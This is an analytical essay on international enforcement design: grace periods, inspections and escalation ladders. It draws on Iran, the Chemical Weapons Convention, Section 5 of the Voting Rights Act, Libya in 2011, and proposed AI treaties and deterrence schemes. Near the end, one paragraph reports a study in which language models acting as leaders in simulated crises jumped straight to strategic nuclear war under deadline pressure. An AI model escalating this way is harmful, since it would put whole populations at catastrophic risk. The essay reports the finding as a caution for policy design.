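On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets the agency check Iran's nuclear material. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to DW. The same day, it declared a plant at Isfahan to the agency. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

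France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day clock for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Their power to do so would have expired on 18 October, ten years after the nuclear deal took effect. At the Security Council on 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions returned on 28 September.

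Iran, Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are valid. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out their argument that the Europeans had not exhausted the earlier steps for settling disputes. The Europeans pointed to a complaint they had made in January 2020. A procedure that should have taken 35 days, unless the parties agreed to extend it, had therefore been either open or lapsed for more than five years. The text was unclear about what happened to an old complaint, so each side could interpret the time limit in its own favour.

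The agency and Iran agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. But Iran cancelled the agreement after the board passed another resolution in November 2025, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, less than 48 hours after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva.

On 17 June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that opened a 60-day window for a wider deal. The window closed in August with nothing concrete agreed, as Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026) reports. By then President Trump had declared the memorandum "over", and Iran's foreign ministry denied that it had contained a binding 60-day deadline, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran denies memorandum with US establishes 60-day deadline* (2026).

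By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said inspectors had long been ready to go back. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming his country for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

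### What each side concludes

Supporters of the strikes can argue that Iran already had a long grace period. In five resolutions since 2020, the IAEA's board had called on Iran to cooperate, and during those years Iran accumulated highly enriched uranium. With breakout time below a week, another deadline would have given it one more chance to finish or hide the work.

Iran can see the same dates as evidence that cooperation offers no protection. The first bombs fell on the day of a planned inspection, and the second campaign began during talks. American intelligence had also judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so on that evidence the strikes responded to Iran's ability to build one, without proof that it had decided to. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has less reason to open its sites during the next grace period.

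The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and American and Iranian officials say Iran has not resumed enrichment. Yet Slattery and colleagues report that the American estimate of the time Iran needed to build a weapon rose only from nine months to one year, and did not change after the 2026 war. By that estimate, the attacks delayed a weapon by about three months. They also ended the inspections that could have shown whether Iran was using that time to build one.

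It is harder to say what the deal's own time limits contributed. They did not bind Israel, which had never joined the deal, or the United States, which had left it. The limits on uranium had made a grace period safe enough to allow. Once Iran exceeded them, a procedure lasting several weeks could give it time to produce enough uranium for a bomb. A drafter could tie the grace period to the danger, for example by capping it at a tenth of the current breakout time. The maximum would have been 36 days at the start and less than one day by May 2025. Iran would have known that each step beyond the uranium limits also shortened the time it had to answer an accusation.

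### Five days' notice, never used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows much less time. A member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, must tell the host which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before its inspectors arrive in the country. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request. The host must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. With the minimum notice, they therefore get access at most 120 hours, or five days, after the host learns which site they will inspect.

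The host can use those days to remove evidence, so the treaty requires that, within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The host can also cover secret equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to accuse another by name and might have to reveal how its spies had found the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent, even if it had moved the weapons in time. The accused state might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military bases or chemical plants. Most governments prefer to ask for clarification, which they can do more quietly. After almost thirty years without a request, the first one would seem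 like an extraordinary accusation, which makes it even harder for a government to request an inspection.

The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. A new rule would be safer if it let inspectors start short-notice visits themselves and choose some sites at random. A visit would then imply no accusation, and the power to inspect would not depend on one government's willingness to quarrel with another.

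### Making the community wait

During a grace period, the outside authority waits before intervening, and the people whom the project endangers bear the risk of the delay. If the community instead needed the authority's approval before acting, everyone who wanted to do something harmless would bear the burden of waiting.

The United States ran such a system for almost half a century. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied mainly to Southern states and counties with a history of keeping Black citizens from voting. Before changing any voting rule, even the location of a polling station, they had to show that the change would not discriminate and get clearance from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington. If the department did not object within 60 days, the change could take effect. If it asked for more information, the 60 days started again when the answer arrived.

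The US Justice Department objected to 14.2 per cent of proposed voting changes in the first decade of Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, but only 0.16 per cent in the last decade before Congress renewed the law in 2006, according to the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). At the later rate, about 624 of every 625 changes were delayed for a review that ended without an objection. The majority treated the fall as a sign that conditions had changed. By five votes to four, the justices struck down the formula that determined which places needed clearance, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Section 5 remained law but applied to almost no places.

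A low refusal rate can also mean that a rule works, because officials who expect a refusal may never propose the change. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in her dissent that the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 voting changes between 1982 and 2006, and that officials had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others. The refusal rate alone cannot show how much discrimination the law prevented, and it would be equally ambiguous for a body that licensed dangerous laboratories.

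Within hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to clear. North Carolina passed a restrictive election law that August. A federal appeals court struck down its main provisions in July 2016, finding that legislators had targeted Black voters. By then the state had already held the 2014 election under some of those provisions, and the court could not restore any votes lost in that election.

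Researchers have since compared places that used to need clearance with places that did not. Catalina Feder and Michael Miller's *Voter Purges After Shelby* (2020) found that the share of voters removed from the rolls rose by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points in formerly covered places. *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (2024), by Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, found that the gap between white and Black turnout grew almost twice as fast in formerly covered places as in similar places elsewhere. But Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White's *Throwing Away the Umbrella* found no general fall in minority turnout in the first elections after the ruling, possibly because campaigners worked harder to mobilise voters. The evidence that officials changed their behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many people stopped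 voting.

Prior approval is easiest to justify when a project could quickly reach a point of no return, the rule covers few harmless projects, and delaying those projects does little harm. Building a mirror bacterium meets these conditions better than moving a polling station does. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act worked partly because a state cannot hold an election under a secret law. But people running a secret laboratory will not apply for permission, so prior approval must be combined with controls on the materials and equipment they would need.

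### Rules for the clock

A drafter needs to decide what happens during a grace period as well as how long it lasts, because the length means little on its own. The four procedures differ a good deal in what happens during that time.

| | Iran deal, disputed access | Iran deal, sanctions | Chemical Weapons Convention | Voting Rights Act, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal limit | 24 days | 65 days | 5 days | 60 days |
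| Clock starts | Request for access | Complaint to the Joint Commission | Notice to the host | Complete application |
| If the deciding body does nothing | No instruction to open the site | Sanctions return | Inspection goes ahead | Change may take effect |
| Must the activity stop meanwhile? | No | No | No | Yes |

The grace period should start when the authority delivers its notice, whether or not the government acknowledges it. If both sides must first agree that the notice is complete, the government can delay the start by asking questions. The Iran deal allowed this because its 24-day limit did not cover the exchange of explanations. Under prior approval, the outside authority can abuse the process instead, by restarting the clock each time it asks for more information. Limiting it to one request and one restart would prevent most of that.

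The countdown should stop only when an inspector confirms that the conduct at issue has halted. Under Resolution 2231, the complaining state could stop the return of sanctions by telling the Security Council that the parties had resolved the issue. That rule keeps the decision away from the accused, but a single government might accept a worthless promise for its own reasons. Any extension should have a new end date, because without one a complaint can go unresolved for years, as the European one did.

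The rules should specify what happens when each body fails to respond. If domestic institutions do not answer by the deadline, the outside authority should be free to take the next step without proving bad faith. If the outside authority fails to decide, the default should depend on which mistake can be undone. Under the Iran deal, sanctions would return unless the Council voted otherwise, but certain nuclear purchases recommended by the Joint Commission could go ahead unless the Council rejected them within five working days. Silence can safely count as approval for a shipment that inspectors can trace later. For a project that could cause irreversible harm, silence should count as refusal, with a right to go to a judge after a fixed date so that an understaffed office cannot ban research by failing to reply.

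A freeze on the work makes the largest difference, because it delays the point of no return by a day for every day it holds. If the authority detects the 45-day project on day 30 and the laboratory stops at once, 15 days of work remain, and domestic institutions can take months to decide. If the laboratory then secretly resumes, the authority has 5 days to find out and decide what to do, because acting takes another 10. Weekly visits would be too slow, but cameras or a resident inspector might be enough. The access procedure in the Iran deal did not require a freeze, so any work at a suspicious site could continue for all 24 days.

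To keep a sponsor from using the notice to finish faster or hide the evidence, the authority can collect satellite images, purchase records and samples before giving notice, and tell a trustworthy regulator first. It can also shorten d by preparing its own response during the grace period. The notice should list the acts that end the period early, such as removing equipment, refusing entry to inspectors or speeding up the work.

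If a government has frozen the project and admitted inspectors, the authority, in turn, should not use force before the deadline unless one of the listed acts has occurred. Without that assurance, a government that fears an attack would be safer moving its most valuable material on the first day.

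## Ordering the steps from inquiry to force

If a project is still running when its grace period ends, the outside authority has to decide what to do next. It can prepare by drawing up an escalation ladder, a list of measures from the mildest to the most intrusive. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularized the image in *On Escalation* (1965), which described 44 rungs between a political crisis and all-out nuclear war. Kahn was describing two rivals trying to outdo each other. An outside authority wants to stop one project with as little damage as possible to the surrounding community, so it needs fewer steps and a good reason for their order.

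### A model ladder

| Step | Cost to the community | Can the authority undo it? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Officials' time | Yes, unless it alerts the sponsor | A specific reason to ask |
| Help to domestic institutions | Little, if the government agrees | Mostly | A gap in law, staff or equipment |
| Public warning | Reputation, perhaps panic | No | Evidence the authority can publish |
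| Inspection | Privacy and trade secrets | Mostly | Specific evidence about a site |
| Temporary freeze | Lost time and money | Mostly, with compensation | A plausible danger that may not wait for an inquiry |
| Sanctions | Livelihoods | Partly | A proven breach, or refusal of an inspection or freeze |
| Disabling the project | Property, perhaps lives | Rarely | Independent sources that agree on the danger and on likely domestic failure |
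| Taking over a public function | Self-government | Slowly | Proof that the institution will keep failing after this project ends |

The steps run roughly from least to most intrusive, but ordering them by reversibility would give a different list. A public warning doesn't require anyone to enter the country, yet the authority can never fully retract it, because some people will remember the accusation and miss the correction. A freeze interferes far more with a laboratory, but the authority can lift it the next day and pay for the lost time. When the evidence is weak, the authority should therefore inspect confidentially before issuing a public warning.

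Help is easy to overlook because it does not look like enforcement. Scher and colleagues recount how the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not spread their skills. Such help suits a government that wants to stop a danger but lacks the means. A government that sponsors the dangerous project could take the money and continue it.

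Sanctions come after a freeze because they hurt people who have nothing to do with the project and, unlike a freeze, let the work continue. They are most useful as pressure to accept an inspection or a freeze.

Taking over a domestic institution, such as a licensing office, comes last, even though it may hurt nobody and disabling a project can kill people. A takeover gives the outside authority continuing power over many other decisions, and it can take a long time to hand that power back. The Security Council placed both Kosovo and East Timor under United Nations administration in 1999. East Timor became independent in 2002, but the mission in Kosovo was still there 25 years after it began, though with far fewer powers.

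Each step also requires a different minimum probability of harm. Suppose, as before, that the threatened loss is 100 units, and that an inspection causes a loss of 0.5 units, a month's freeze 2 and disabling the project 10. If each step would prevent the threatened loss, the probability of harm must exceed 0.5 per cent for the inspection, 2 per cent for the freeze and 10 per cent for disabling the project. If disabling the project also carries a 5 per cent chance of causing an equally large catastrophe, such as a war, that last threshold rises to 15 per cent. More forceful steps should also require better evidence, so that one informant's tip can justify asking a question but not destroying a laboratory.

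### Does "last resort" mean last in time?

Governments have argued about the order of these steps mainly over mass atrocities. In 2000, Canada convened a commission on when outsiders may intervene, after the world had failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval. The commission's report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), allowed military action only as a "last resort". Under this standard, governments must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to believe that milder measures would fail, but they need not have tried every option, because there is often no time.

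World leaders adopted a narrower version at a summit in 2005. In the text, which the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009) reproduces, they promised collective action through the Security Council "should peaceful means be inadequate" and national authorities be "manifestly failing" to protect their people from genocide and similar crimes. Under this wording, the Council can judge sanctions inadequate before it has imposed any.

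In the same 2009 report, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon divided the responsibility into three pillars: the state's own duty to protect its people, help from other states, and a timely and decisive response when the state manifestly fails. He wrote that there was "no set sequence" from one pillar to the next. But according to the United Nations record of that year's General Assembly debate, a delegation insisted that states follow the pillars in order. Olásolo (2011), in *The Role of the International Criminal Court in Preventing Atrocity Crimes*, likewise held that outsiders need to react to atrocities only if preventive measures fail.

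### Libya in 2011

Libyans began protesting against Muammar Gaddafi in February 2011, and his forces fired on them. On 26 February the Security Council adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the Gaddafi family's assets and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Nineteen days later, as government troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of an occupation. Ten members voted for it and five, including Brazil, abstained. Air strikes began on 19 March.

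The Council's asset freezes could not stop Gaddafi's tanks, and he would probably have retaken Benghazi before it was clear whether the sanctions worked. The decision to authorize force therefore met the 2001 commission's test of last resort, if the danger was real. Gaddafi had promised to show the rebels in Benghazi no mercy. But a committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support the claim that he would have ordered a massacre, and noted that his forces had retaken other towns without attacking civilians.

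The committee also found that the coalition had secured Benghazi's civilians in less than 24 hours. The campaign continued for seven months, until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Its defenders pointed out that his forces were besieging other cities, such as Misrata, and argued that civilians would not be safe while he held power. Critics answered that the Council had authorised the protection of civilians, and that the coalition had used this permission to change the government. Russia's ambassador cited Libya when Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October.

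The next month Brazil proposed a set of rules called "responsibility while protecting". It demanded that the three pillars follow "a strict line of political subordination and chronological sequencing" (quoted in GPPi 2013). Brazil also wanted states to exhaust all peaceful means and analyse the likely consequences before using force. It feared that governments might misuse the doctrine for purposes such as regime change.

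*Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2013), the record of a conference held by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, says that Ban's 2012 report favoured a logical sequence that need not be chronological. On this view, force may sometimes be the most suitable option even if nobody has yet tried milder measures. The record adds that Brazil eventually withdrew its demand for political subordination.

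Brazil's sequence would have slowed the decision of 17 March, but the overreach came after the bombing had begun. Resolution 1973 did not specify an event that would end the permission to use force. If the permission had lapsed once Gaddafi's troops were no longer threatening Benghazi, the coalition would have had to return to the Council before helping the rebels to win. Brazil also asked the Council to monitor how states carried out its resolutions, which came closer to addressing the overreach.

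### A treaty with deadlines in hours

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban large AI training runs and set up an agency to enforce the ban.

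Under Article XI, a member state that suspects another must notify it and the agency. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and 5 days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can go to the agency's 15-member council, which decides by majority.

Article X lets the council order a challenge inspection on credible information, with or without a complaint. The host must open the site within 24 hours. During that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

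Protective Actions under Article XII range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI facilities. They require credible evidence and must be necessary and proportionate. They are a last resort, so a state should normally try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action as a pretext for regime change. Such rules would have been useful in Libya, where an intervention authorized to protect civilians ended in regime change.

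If everyone met the deadlines, inspectors could enter a site about six days after a complaint, not counting the time the council took to decide. Articles X and XI set no limit on that time, which is a serious gap in such a fast procedure.

Members can also bypass the ladder easily. Any member may take Protective Actions on its own judgement, and the council reviews them only afterwards. The duty to try milder measures does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since Article XII justifies pre-emptive action by the "scale and speed" of the threat, a government could describe almost any suspected project as time-sensitive. The drafters could narrow the exception by requiring the government to state the date after which a milder step would be too late, and to give its evidence for it.

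The agreement that Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published in November 2025 keeps these deadlines and the same exception but changes who decides. Its council initially consists of the United States and China, and an inspection needs consensus, so each can block an inspection of itself. Each would also run its own verification effort. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states up to ten days to answer a request for clarification, and that even five may prove too long for AI. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before using force, but concede that no agreement can make them wait. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert war by giving frightened states workable alternatives.

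The consensus rule could defeat that purpose. If China vetoed an inspection of a Chinese data centre, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence, without an inspection that might have shown force was unnecessary. A majority vote among 15 states avoids the deadlock, but the two leading AI powers may be less willing to join a treaty that lets other countries send inspectors into their laboratories.

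### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, assume a world with no central authority. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they think the prospect of sabotage can deter the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

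Their example ladder runs from espionage through hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They want governments to make the steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and to build large data centres far from cities. The ladder does not include requests for information or offers of help. States can demand inspections, but they get them by threatening sabotage. Each rival decides for itself whether another's project is dangerous, even though it has an interest in seeing a competitor fail.

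In the MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis doubts that rivals could agree on a red line or tell when a state had crossed it. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line. Abecassis objects that this is so close to superintelligence that rivals would have little time to react, and that a state could approach it in increments too small to justify an attack. He also finds the argument about inspections circular, because rivals are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to punish a crossing that they need inspections to detect. He would draw earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

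Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two errors that poor visibility could cause. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or they might miss a better algorithm, as many of them failed to foresee the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Closer spying would reduce both errors, but a rival may treat it as theft or as preparation for an attack.

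Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threats "unilateral and coercive" and doubt that they would deter a determined state, because abandoning a project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a superintelligent American AI to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage American projects, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

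Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their framework. They keep automated AI research as a red line and cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They argue that if talks fail, early, limited sabotage can show a state that it has crossed a line.

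Racing is dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation, but argues that deterrence would probably be temporary because better chips and algorithms keep changing what rivals would have to stop.

Their defence of ambiguity suits a rival better than an outside authority. A rival needs only to frighten its opponent, but a community that has accepted outside supervision should know what it may build. Sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because a target that does not notice a hidden attack learns nothing, and one that does notice has to guess who was responsible and what they wanted. The problem could be worse with AI, since *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states' red lines are unclear and that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.

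Some of the RAND critics would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less disastrous and states would have less reason to strike first. Resilience could help against a hostile government with better AI, but probably much less against a superintelligent system that nobody controls.

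### Why a gradual ladder can backfire

A ladder with many small steps looks safer than one with a few large ones, but *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) shows that extra steps can make a crisis less stable. In its simplified model, two rivals take turns to climb. Each must go up at least one rung and at most m, and whoever has to cross the threshold at the top loses. On a ladder of N rungs, the player who moves first loses against a perfect opponent exactly when

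N ≡ 1 (mod m + 1),

meaning that N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m + 1.

Suppose two players take turns climbing a ladder, each must climb one or two rungs per turn, and whoever reaches the top loses. With four rungs, the first player loses, so neither side wants to start. With five, the first player can climb one rung and leave the opponent facing four, so starting becomes attractive. Real governments can stay where they are or climb down, so this arithmetic is no guide to how many steps a policy should have. But it is a reason not to assume that more steps always mean more restraint.

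Almost every step an outside authority takes, like notice at the start of a grace period, may lead the target to hide the work or speed it up. Even force can have this effect. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. Defenders of the raid reply that it denied Iraq a reactor that could have made plutonium for a bomb.

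Even a mild first step can do harm by warning the target. Suppose a laboratory has 40 days of work left on a project and the authority needs 10 days to disable it. A request for information takes 7 days, and preparing an inspection takes another 14. At the laboratory's current pace, the authority could do both and still have time to disable the project. But if the request prompts the laboratory to work twice as fast, it will finish on day 20. When the authority receives an unhelpful answer on day 7, only 13 days remain. It must decide within 3 days whether to disable the project, and it no longer has time to prepare an inspection.

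If the authority instead prepares the inspection in secret, the inspectors arrive on day 14, when the laboratory has 26 days of work left. Even if the laboratory doubles its speed, the authority has 3 days to decide, and by then its inspectors have seen the work. If it had started with the mildest step, it would have had to choose between violence and inaction with less information.

### When to skip a step

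Let R be the number of days left before the point of no return, t the days needed to try a step and see whether it works, and d the days needed for the measure the authority would use if it fails. There is time to try the step if

t + d < R,

with R calculated at the speed the target could reach once it has been warned. This condition rules out slow sanctions against a fast project, even though sanctions are milder than force.

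Time pressure can also lead to rash decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models act as leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They generally escalated through intermediate steps, but under deadline pressure GPT-5.2 and Gemini could jump from conventional operations straight to strategic nuclear war. Language models are not governments, but the result is a reason to limit how many steps an authority can skip when it says time is short.

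English courts have a useful precedent for acting without warning. In *Anton Piller v. Manufacturing Processes* (1976), the Court of Appeal let a German manufacturer search the premises of its British agent, which it suspected of passing confidential information to competitors, without notifying the agent first. The judges required an extremely strong initial case, very serious potential damage, and clear evidence that the other side had incriminating material and might destroy it. The manufacturer had to promise to pay damages if the order proved unjustified, and the other side could ask a judge to cancel it. An outside authority could adopt similar rules:

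1. It may skip a step that would take too long, has no realistic chance of working, or would give the sponsor a dangerous warning.
2. It must then choose the mildest remaining step that can still succeed.
3. It must have the evidence that this step normally requires, however little time is left.
4. It must hear the community's side as soon as a warning can no longer do harm, and pay compensation if the alarm was false.

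In Libya, the first rule would have let the Council move past sanctions within 19 days. The second rule would have supported halting the advance on Benghazi, but a campaign to help the rebels win would have needed a separate justification.

### Freezing early and rewarding openness

A sponsor may speed up its work after a warning, so the authority should be able to freeze the work when it first requests information, if the evidence meets the lower threshold for a freeze. The freeze should expire after a short period unless an independent body renews it. Otherwise, the authority could effectively ban harmless research through a series of temporary freezes.

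The If Anyone Builds It treaty partly does this. Its agency can pause a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities. Article VII also requires operators to switch off AI hardware if inspectors cannot verify that nobody is using it for prohibited work, so the agency does not have to prove a violation first. But during the 24 hours before a challenge inspection, Article X lets officials search people and vehicles without automatically stopping the computers, so someone could still send a trained AI model out of the building over a cable. An automatic freeze for those hours would prevent this with little disruption, provided that hospitals and other essential services could keep running. It would not help against a hidden site or a government that ignored the order.

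Governments also need a reason to open their sites before anyone forces them to. An authority could offer a longer grace period, a promise not to accuse them publicly, or relief from sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues add that transparency can protect data centres that only run consumer services, because rivals would be less likely to mistake these centres for a threat.

Libya shows how fragile such rewards can be. In December 2003 Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. Less than eight years later, American and British forces were bombing his army. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. Western governments could fairly answer that the deal had never given Gaddafi permission to attack his own people. Even so, a ruler deciding whether to admit inspectors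 will remember what happened to Gaddafi. Rewards are more credible if they arrive early and the authority can withdraw them only for reasons it listed in advance.

Generous rewards can also encourage governments to start dangerous projects so that somebody will pay them to stop. Protecting informants carries less of that risk. Both MIRI drafts would forbid retaliation against people who report violations, cancel contract terms that silence them, and require member states to offer asylum to them and their families. An informant can alert the authority without alerting the sponsor, which gives the authority more time to try milder steps first.

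## Choosing who decides and protecting self-government afterwards

A drafter has to choose who decides whether the evidence justifies a freeze or a raid. It has to be someone both sides have some reason to trust, because a government that fears a rival's laboratory has reason to exaggerate the danger, and the government that hosts the laboratory has reason to deny it. The drafter also has to make sure that the community gets its powers back afterwards.

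### Making both sides answer for their forecasts

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, worked out a procedure for deciding on preventive force, meaning military action against a harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they would allow it only under these rules:

1. A state that wants to act must first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states.
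2. It must show its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial review.
3. After the intervention, the reviewers check whether the force was proportionate and whether supporters and opponents had made accurate claims beforehand.
4. Depending on the findings, either the intervening states or the states that opposed them face penalties.
5. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which must apply similar checks.

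An intervener that proves wrong would owe compensation and, if it had occupied the country, would lose much of its say in running it. If the intervener proves right, states that stayed out could have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace, according to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018). Both sides would then have a reason to be honest about the danger.

A permanent member of the Security Council could veto any penalty against itself. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, so that nine of the fifteen members could decide without a veto. But a permanent member could refuse to agree to this. It could also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural, under a statement that the great powers issued in 1945.

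Secret evidence is harder to deal with. A government with an informant inside a laboratory cannot safely brief fifteen others, since one of them may warn the laboratory's sponsor. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubts that a state considering war would share all it knew, and adds that group discussion does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

The Security Council has faced this problem with its sanctions on suspected terrorists. In October 2001 it froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's Court of Justice annulled the Union's measures against him because he had had no real chance to contest them. The Council has since appointed an ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from the list and can see some confidential material. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove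 a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the name or one member refers the case to the full Council. An outside authority could likewise show its secret evidence to one or two trusted reviewers, although they could see only what governments chose to give them.

Reviewers also have to judge a harm that never happened. They can check a claim about existing facts, as investigators did in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, but not what would have happened without the intervention. A raid may also destroy evidence of the facts they could have checked.

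Suppose half of all interventions are against real dangers, and reviewers can confirm 40 per cent of those dangers and never confirm a false one. In 100 interventions, they would confirm 20 real dangers and leave 80 cases unconfirmed, 30 of which were also real. If they penalised every unconfirmed case, they would punish the authority for stopping 30 of the 50 real dangers. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the authority described its evidence honestly and acted reasonably on it. Buchanan and Keohane's review would cover whether the authority acted reasonably as well as whether it had the facts right.

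This procedure requires a review only after an intervention, so states that block one may escape scrutiny. Drafters should also require a review after any disaster that a blocked intervention might have prevented. Even then, a penalty would do little to deter a state that expected a catastrophe to leave nobody able to enforce it.

Banta objects that the procedure does too little about what happens after the fighting. He argues that even if the 2003 invasion of Iraq had gone through the procedure, the war would probably still have done disproportionate harm, partly because people have good reason to resent a preventive attack on their country. Buchanan's general answer to critics is that they assume today's incentives, which the procedure would change. No experiment can settle that dispute, but Banta's objection applies mainly to wars that topple a government and much less to an inspection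 or a month's freeze.

### Who should decide

The number of decision-makers who must agree strongly affects both false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose that each of five governments recognises 90 per cent of real dangers and mistakes 20 per cent of harmless projects for dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Who can order an intervention | Chance of acting on a real danger | Chance of acting against a harmless project |
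|---|---|---|
| One particular government | 90% | 20% |
| Any of the five, acting alone | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| A majority of the five | 99% | 6% |
| All five together | 59% | 0.03% |

If each government may act alone, the most easily alarmed of them decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Acting alone is fast and makes secrecy easier, but it produces the most false alarms, even when every government is honest.

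A council whose members all hold vetoes almost never acts on a false alarm, but it misses many real dangers. It can move quickly when its members agree, as the Security Council did over Libya in 2011, but may never act when they disagree. If one of the five governments sponsors the project and always votes against intervention, a council that requires unanimity can never intervene, but one that decides by majority would still act on about 95 per cent of real dangers. Governments share intelligence and make the same mistakes, so majority voting is less accurate in practice than in the table.

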